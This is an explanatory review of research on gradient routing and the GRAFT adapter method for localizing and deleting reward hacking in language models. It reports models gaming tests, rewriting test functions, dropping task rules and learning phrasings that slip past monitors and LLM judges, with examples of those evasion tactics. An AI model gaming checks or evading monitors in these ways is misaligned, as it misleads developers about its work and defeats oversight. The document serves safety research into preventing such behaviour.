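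A related design may avoid the loss in performance by letting the shared part of the model learn from all the data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 shared neurons learned from every article, and each article also used its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. A fact found in only one article tends to end up in that article's neurons, because other articles keep overwriting it in the shared ones. Switching off an article's neurons removed facts unique to it and left facts that also appeared elsewhere. The model matched a standard transformer on general language tests.

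Ghosal and colleagues criticize earlier gradient routing for preventing the model from learning jointly across sources. This criticism applies less to GRAM, whose core learns from some of the specialist text. The method Ghosal and colleagues propose would probably work poorly for values, at least if each article is treated as a source, because it moves whatever many sources have in common into the shared neurons. A disposition such as hostility could appear in thousands of otherwise unrelated documents and so end up in those neurons.

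### The case for supervising where learning happens

Gradient routing is part of a research agenda called selective modularity. Ordinary training supervises only a model's outputs, and many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere. Supporters of the agenda want developers to also use labels to shape the network's internals, but only for the few properties that matter most for safety, leaving ordinary training to organize the rest.

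Proponents argue that gradient routing makes better use of imperfect labels. If developers penalize the bad behaviour they detect, the model may learn to misbehave in ways they can't detect. Routing doesn't change the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for hiding the behaviour. Absorption could then extend the effect to unlabelled cases. One proposal is a physics assistant that knows little about human society or computer security. Filtering out every reference to human society would leave almost no text to train on, but routing a few central concepts might remove much of the knowledge that depends on them.

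Confining a property to a known part of the network would also leave interpretability researchers less to search. The agenda's supporters recognize that it could fail. The structure might reduce capability too much, or the properties that developers can separate might not matter for safety. Some abilities may also be too entangled to separate, since much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology.

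Cloud and colleagues gave an early demonstration with behaviour instead of knowledge. They trained a small agent to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which they wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they didn't. The agent's network had one expert for each goal. The researchers could check which goal the agent had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. When they could check, they routed the update to the matching expert. Otherwise, they trained the whole network as usual.

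The researchers then switched off the ghost expert and tested the agent on grids where the ghost was closer and nobody was checking. With labels for only 4% of episodes, the agent reached the diamond 70% of the time. Another agent, penalized for reaching the ghost whenever the researchers could check, learned to go to the ghost when they couldn't. This is evidence that goals can be separated, but the two goals were simple, the researchers knew both in advance, and each had its own expert from the start.

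### From knowledge to dispositions

The language-model experiments measure how well a model predicts text about a subject. Removing a subject is different from removing a value, since a model that knows no virology can still lie. Instruction-tuning a GRAM model is also untested, so nobody knows whether the separation would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this training could strengthen or erode it.

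Developers would need labels for a disposition before they could remove it in the same way. A virology paper is easy to label by its source, but deceit appears in novels, court records and history books, which also contain much that a model needs to learn. Routing whole documents would put some of that knowledge into the module, and single words such as "lie" would not reliably show whether a passage encourages lying.

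The disposition would also have to rely on features that unlabelled examples share, or the module couldn't absorb them. Nadaf's results are encouraging because the reckless persona used similar directions across four unrelated subjects. But a model may need some of the same features to recognize deceit. If ablation removed those features too, the model might become easier to fool without becoming more honest.

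Ablation also has to leave a suitable behavior in place. Removing a model's knowledge of virology only leaves it ignorant of the subject, but a model that has lost its tendency to flatter must still respond somehow to a user's bad poem. In the grid, switching off the ghost expert left an expert that had learned to reach the diamond. Cloud and colleagues note that their approach depends on the remaining network behaving coherently, which isn't guaranteed in general.

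A removed disposition may be easier to restore than removed knowledge. A model that has lost virology must relearn thousands of facts to recover it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned with a single rank-1 adapter, so instilling a disposition may take only a very small change. Resistance to relearning biology is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist relearning malice.

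Later training can also create new dispositions. A module built in pretraining would capture them only if it stayed attached and absorbed the new learning, or if developers kept routing gradients after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the second approach to reward hacking, using adapters on a frozen model.

To test this directly, researchers could route pretraining text to a module based on the disposition the text expresses, instruction-tune the whole model, and then delete the module. They could then fine-tune the remaining model on bad medical advice and ask it about unrelated subjects. If it became misaligned as quickly as a dense model of similar ability, deleting the module would have removed the text's influence on prediction without giving developers lasting control over the model's values.

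## Gradient routing against reward hacking

Developers can also route gradients after pretraining, when a model may learn to cheat for reward. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published a method for this called gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), which extends the grid-world experiment by Cloud and colleagues to language models. The model trains with two adapters attached. What it learns from detected cheating goes into one adapter, which developers delete before deployment.

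GRAFT is the closest test so far of whether separation can control a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. If the separation works, deleting the adapter should also remove undetected cheating.

### Why penalties teach undetected hacking

The obvious remedy for reward hacking is for developers to flag suspicious answers with a monitor and reduce their reward. The monitor may be a keyword filter, a second language model acting as a judge, or a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's activations). All of these make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters as much as the number.

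Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the model could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks at random and takes away the 3 points each time. A hack then earns, on average,

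0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earned an average reward of about 1.25, even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly flagged some honest answers. Honest attempts therefore earn more than hacks on average. But suppose the monitor misses 10% of hacks because they all contain a reassuring comment. Once the model learns to add that comment, every hack earns 3.5.

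The experiments fit this account. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. With a real probe or judge, most runs still ended in hacking. With the judge, the share of hacks that came with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were weakly linked to the judge's errors, so they are probably only part of how the model evaded it.

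Replacing the judge late in training may not help much. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%.

Better-designed penalties do work in some cases. In another task, the model wrote short biographies and could earn more reward by inventing facts. A penalty based on the original judge made no difference. With a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems, the hacking rate was 86 percentage points lower than without a monitor. GRAFT should therefore be compared with a carefully designed penalty, which is harder to beat than a simple one.

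### Which adapter learns from what

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small feed-forward networks to each layer, the retain adapter R and the forget adapter F. The layer's feed-forward output becomes

MLP(x) + R(x) + F(x)

where MLP is the original feed-forward network. In Qwen3-8B, the two adapters together have about 57 million parameters, or 0.7% of the model. They have no effect when training begins. After that, the kind of attempt determines which adapter learns.

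| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | Both |
| Main task, flagged | Both | Forget adapter only, at double strength |
| Anchor task | Retain adapter only | Retain adapter only |

An anchor environment is a similar task in which the model can't reward hack. The model attempts this task in its deployment configuration, so the retain adapter gets some training without the forget adapter. After training, developers delete the forget adapter.

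One of the team's small tests shows how this differs from a penalty. The model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?", and a correct answer earns 1 point. The reward is deliberately flawed and adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags the last three words but misses "indeed".

The training algorithm, GRPO, collects a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above a baseline, normally the group's average reward. GRAFT instead uses the average reward of the unflagged answers. The table shows a hypothetical group of four answers (the real groups had 32) and the effect of a 2-point penalty.

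| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward after penalty | Reward minus GRAFT's baseline | Adapters that learn in GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | −0.05 | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −0.9 | +0.05 | Forget |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | +0.05 | Both |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −1.9 | −0.95 | Forget |

With the penalty, "indeed" scores best, and in the real experiment the penalized model learned to say it consistently. Ward and colleagues call this a monitor-exploiting policy. With GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" score the same, so the model gains nothing by switching to the word the monitor misses.

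The table also shows that the retain adapter learns from the "indeed" answer too, and that answer scores above the baseline. The routing rule alone doesn't stop the retain adapter from learning undetected hacks, so GRAFT's success depends on something else limiting that learning.

Several details of the method stop the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. Flagged answers train one adapter instead of two, so the method doubles their gradients to keep the model from learning detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones. The Adam optimizer would largely cancel this doubling, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the team has Adam measure that size before any masking or doubling. The method also leaves flagged answers out of the baseline, because they tend to have high rewards. If they were included, most unflagged answers would fall below the baseline,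 and the retain adapter would mostly learn what not to do.

Ward and colleagues tried LoRA adapters as well and found that they separated behaviour less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix add up to a single change, W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each could be any matrix at all, the loss would have the same gradient with respect to both:

∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂

Every unflagged answer would then teach the two adapters the same thing. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted than this, but the team expects a weaker effect. The feed-forward adapters have their own neurons, so they can learn different things from the same answer.

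### An arithmetic game with a weak monitor

The main experiment used a task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, it can reach 98 from 44, 19 and 35 by adding them. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and gets full reward if its own test passes. It can therefore cheat by making the test accept anything, removing the rule that it must use each number once, or changing the problem to an easier one.

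Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight models learned these hacks from reinforcement learning alone. Many more did so after fine-tuning on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same fine-tuning, after which it hacked in 4.7% of its attempts.

A penalty can work on this task if the detector has no blind spot. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized every hack, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hacked less than 20% of the time and kept improving at the game. Ward and colleagues gave their detector a large blind spot. It caught every test that accepted any answer but missed all other hacks. The penalized model completely stopped writing such tests, but in about 26% of its attempts it removed the rule that each number be used once.

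A developer who saw only the reward and the monitor's flags could easily have thought this model was honest. When the team left out GRAFT and chose the best model using only that information, they picked a penalized model that hacked 28% of the time.

With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the team deleted the forget adapter, hacking of all kinds fell to 1.6%, below the rate before reinforcement learning. The model also got better at the game. On a version without the files, where hacking is impossible, its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's according to the main text, or 19 points higher according to the appendix (79.2% versus 60.2%).

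The most informative comparison is with a version that had the same two adapters and the same deletion but ignored the monitor, so both adapters learned from every attempt at the main task. This version solved about as many problems but still hacked in roughly 22% of attempts. The result therefore comes from routing the updates, not merely from attaching and deleting an adapter.

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and models trained with these methods solved fewer problems than those trained with GRAFT. Training only on the anchor task, a set of LeetCode programming problems, taught no hacking but improved arithmetic only slightly. Removing the anchor updates from GRAFT made no significant difference in this setting.

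GRAFT's lead depends on how often the model can hack. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, the model could still learn honest arithmetic from the other half. Inoculation prompting then did as well as GRAFT on both measures, and models trained with each method solved about the same number of problems. The team also tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and preventative steering, but not for inoculation prompting, which may have put that method at a disadvantage.

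### Does the hacking spread, and does deletion stop it?

Khalifa and colleagues found that a model that learns to cheat at one task can also cheat at others, which is the main concern for value generalization. After reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game, Qwen3-8B cheated more often on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Cheating rose from 3% to 17% of the answers that passed the visible tests.

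Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT for the same kind of spread, using HumanEval and LeetCode problems in a similar two-file format. The table shows the percentage of attempts that involved reward hacking.

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT with both adapters | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT after deleting the forget adapter | 1.2% | 9.9% |

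On LeetCode, the model with both adapters usually cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its code. This is impossible in the arithmetic game, so the forget adapter had learned something broader than the hack it was trained on. Deleting the adapter removed this wider cheating as well as the original behaviour. This is better evidence about a disposition than a drop in a model's virology score, because the adapter affected tasks and methods of cheating that were absent from its training.

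The LeetCode result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the retain adapter had been trained on honest LeetCode solutions during the anchor updates. HumanEval is a cleaner test, but hacking there was rarer and varied a lot between runs. The spread of hacking was also limited, since in four of five variants that looked less like the training task, the model with both adapters hacked at about the same rate as the original model. These tests measured only reward hacking, so they don't show whether GRAFT would prevent the broader misalignment that can follow from it.

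### Six toy tasks

The team trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on six artificial tasks to see how GRAFT behaves under different conditions. In each task, hacking is possible on half of the prompts.

| Task | Hack | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
| Add two numbers | Adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" | Answers without "indeed" |
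| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other characters added |
| Answer questions about objects | Adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" | Answers with only "indeed" |
| Name a city's country | Adding words such as "indeed" and "actually" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Answer questions in a given persona | Flattering the user | Flattery without the word "beautiful" |

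Penalizing flagged answers nearly eliminated the hacks the monitor could detect but left high rates of those it couldn't. Leaving flagged answers out of training had the same result, since the model still learned from the hacks the monitor missed. GRAFT led to the least hacking of any method tested and improved task performance over the original model, although penalizing flagged answers often improved it more.

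GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the hacks it could recognize, and it did better than a penalty at every flagging rate tested.

Anchor updates mattered more here than in the arithmetic game. Without them, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third. The team couldn't find good separate anchor tasks for such a small model, so it used the same tasks with only the retain adapter on and penalized answers the monitor flagged. The retain adapter therefore did train against the monitor, but on only a fifth of the samples.

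To study what GRAFT can do when penalties train a model to evade detection, the researchers adjusted the hacks and blind spots until penalties failed. Their results therefore can't show how often this happens in practice. Wong and colleagues' runs with real judges and probes suggest this is fairly common, at least in a small model with simple penalties.

### Copying examples from stronger models

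Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by more capable models, and those solutions may include hacks. Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B and *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 331 computer tasks whose automatic checks a model can fool. It contains 3,632 records of leading models exploiting the checks and 2,352 records of legitimate attempts.

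Half of the training records showed hacking, and the team labelled a random fifth of those. Only the forget adapter learned from the labelled hacks. Both adapters learned from nearly all the other records, about 44% of which also showed hacking. A random 1% of the unlabelled records, including hacks, served as anchors.

The team then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling them to pass the checks by exploiting the checks' weaknesses. With the prompt, the models hacked at the following rates.

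| Model | Tasks hacked when told to hack |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without further training | About 30% |
| Trained after removing every hack from the data | About 30% |
| Two adapters, one deleted, no routing | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. The researchers read its attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task properly. The result comes from one training run and one attempt at each task, and zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true hack rate of up to about 3%.

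Deleting the forget adapter can't fully explain the hacking rate of zero, because the original model hacked about 30% of the time without any adapter. Its weights were frozen, so the retain adapter must have learned something that reduces hacking. Perhaps the forget adapter made the model so likely to hack that the retain adapter learned to counteract it on the honest examples, and this effect remained after the deletion. Drake and Eberstadt saw something like the reverse when they subtracted a misalignment direction during training and got a more misaligned model.

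Ignoring the prompt isn't necessarily good behaviour. The prompt describes the model as an authorized tester in an isolated environment, and a company looking for holes in its own checks would want the model to comply. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

Without the prompt, most of the differences disappeared. Every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, except training with no intervention and training with only the labelled hacks removed. The version without routing was among those under 5%, and it solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. So in this experiment, GRAFT has a clear advantage only when someone asks the model to cheat.

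### Why undetected hacks might disappear

Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms that could limit what the retain adapter learns from undetected hacks.

One explanation is that the model may never explore the undetectable hacks. In the arithmetic game, it quickly learned the detectable hack, which already earned full reward, so it had little to gain from finding another. The undetectable hacks never became common in training. This explanation can't account for the Qwen3-32B result, because the examples there were fixed in advance. It also can't account for the results on some of the toy tasks, where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

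The forget adapter may also act as an inoculation adapter that the model learns during training, so that undetected hacks change the retain adapter less. However, GRAFT did better than an ordinary inoculation adapter in the Qwen3-32B experiment, so the benefits of a fixed inoculation adapter don't fully explain GRAFT's results.

The remaining possibility is absorption, in which undetected hacks would mainly strengthen the forget adapter's existing features for hacking. The evidence for this is weak. In unpublished trials on the toy tasks, gradient sizes didn't differ between the adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues reported for their own models.

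If GRAFT works mainly by preventing exploration, it may fail when the detectable hack earns less reward than an undetectable one, because further exploration could then still increase the model's reward.

### When GRAFT fails

GRAFT can't remove undetected hacks if what the forget adapter learns doesn't extend to them. In the addition task, the monitor normally caught answers containing "indeed". When the team swapped which hacks the monitor caught and which it missed, the finished model hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other tasks. Developers would find it hard to predict which case they were in, since they don't know what their monitor misses.

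Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills. Honest answers train both adapters, so the forget adapter may hold part of what the model learns about the task. In the four programming variants where hacking hadn't spread, deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. A monitor that mistakenly flagged honest work would make this loss worse, because only the forget adapter would learn from that work. The experiments varied how many hacks the monitor missed, but not how often it flagged honest work.

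GRAFT also struggles when the model hacks on every attempt. In a harder version of the sorting task, the prompts gave the model no clear sign of when copying the list would earn a reward. The model copied the list every time, so it produced no sorted lists for the retain adapter to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it made copying less rewarding. GRAFT doesn't change the reward, which protects against evasion but also means it can't steer the model towards honest attempts.

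Developers can combine the two approaches, for instance by using some monitors to set penalties and others to route updates. Ward and colleagues recommend weighing the risk that a penalty teaches the model to evade monitors against how much better the model learns from a penalty than from routing.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning used models of at most 8 billion parameters, trained them on single answers instead of long tasks, and never used a language model as the monitor. Wong and colleagues tested the judges and probes that developers are likely to use, but only with penalties and filtering. An obvious next experiment is to run GRAFT in the environments Wong and colleagues used, with the same monitors.

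### Routing without labels

GRAFT needs a monitor that can recognize at least some hacks. An independent researcher with a single graphics card tried to replace the monitor with a steering vector. The researcher calculated the vector much like a persona vector, from about 20 pairs of programming solutions, each with one honest solution and one that cheated. Training would then route an answer according to how far its activations pointed in the vector's direction.

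Routing reduced hacking from 32.3% of test answers to zero. A placebo direction, calculated from texts about vampires and werewolves, also reduced it to zero, although it should have had nothing to do with cheating. A random direction reduced it to 9.4%.

The placebo exposed a flaw in the set-up. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made hacks from another source into the early training batches, but no ready-made honest solutions. Sorting the answers therefore only required separating the model's own writing from someone else's, which almost any meaningful direction could do. When the model wrote all the answers itself, none of the vectors sorted them reliably. On a measure where 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.5, and even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69.

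The researcher then dropped the routing and used the same kind of pairs to set the adapters' starting weights. One adapter started out pointing towards cheating and the other away from it, in the hope that each would learn the matching behaviour. The hacking rate was 0.529 with both adapters on and 0.195 with the cheating adapter reset to its starting state, a fall of about 63%.

That is well short of GRAFT's results, and the starting direction may have contributed little. When the researcher swapped the two directions, keeping the adapter that had started out pointing towards cheating, the hacking rate was only 0.22. The share of problems solved was also similar, at 0.15 compared with 0.172. With test sets of about 32 prompts, these differences are too small to show that the direction mattered. Much of the fall in hacking may have come from removing half of what the model had learned.
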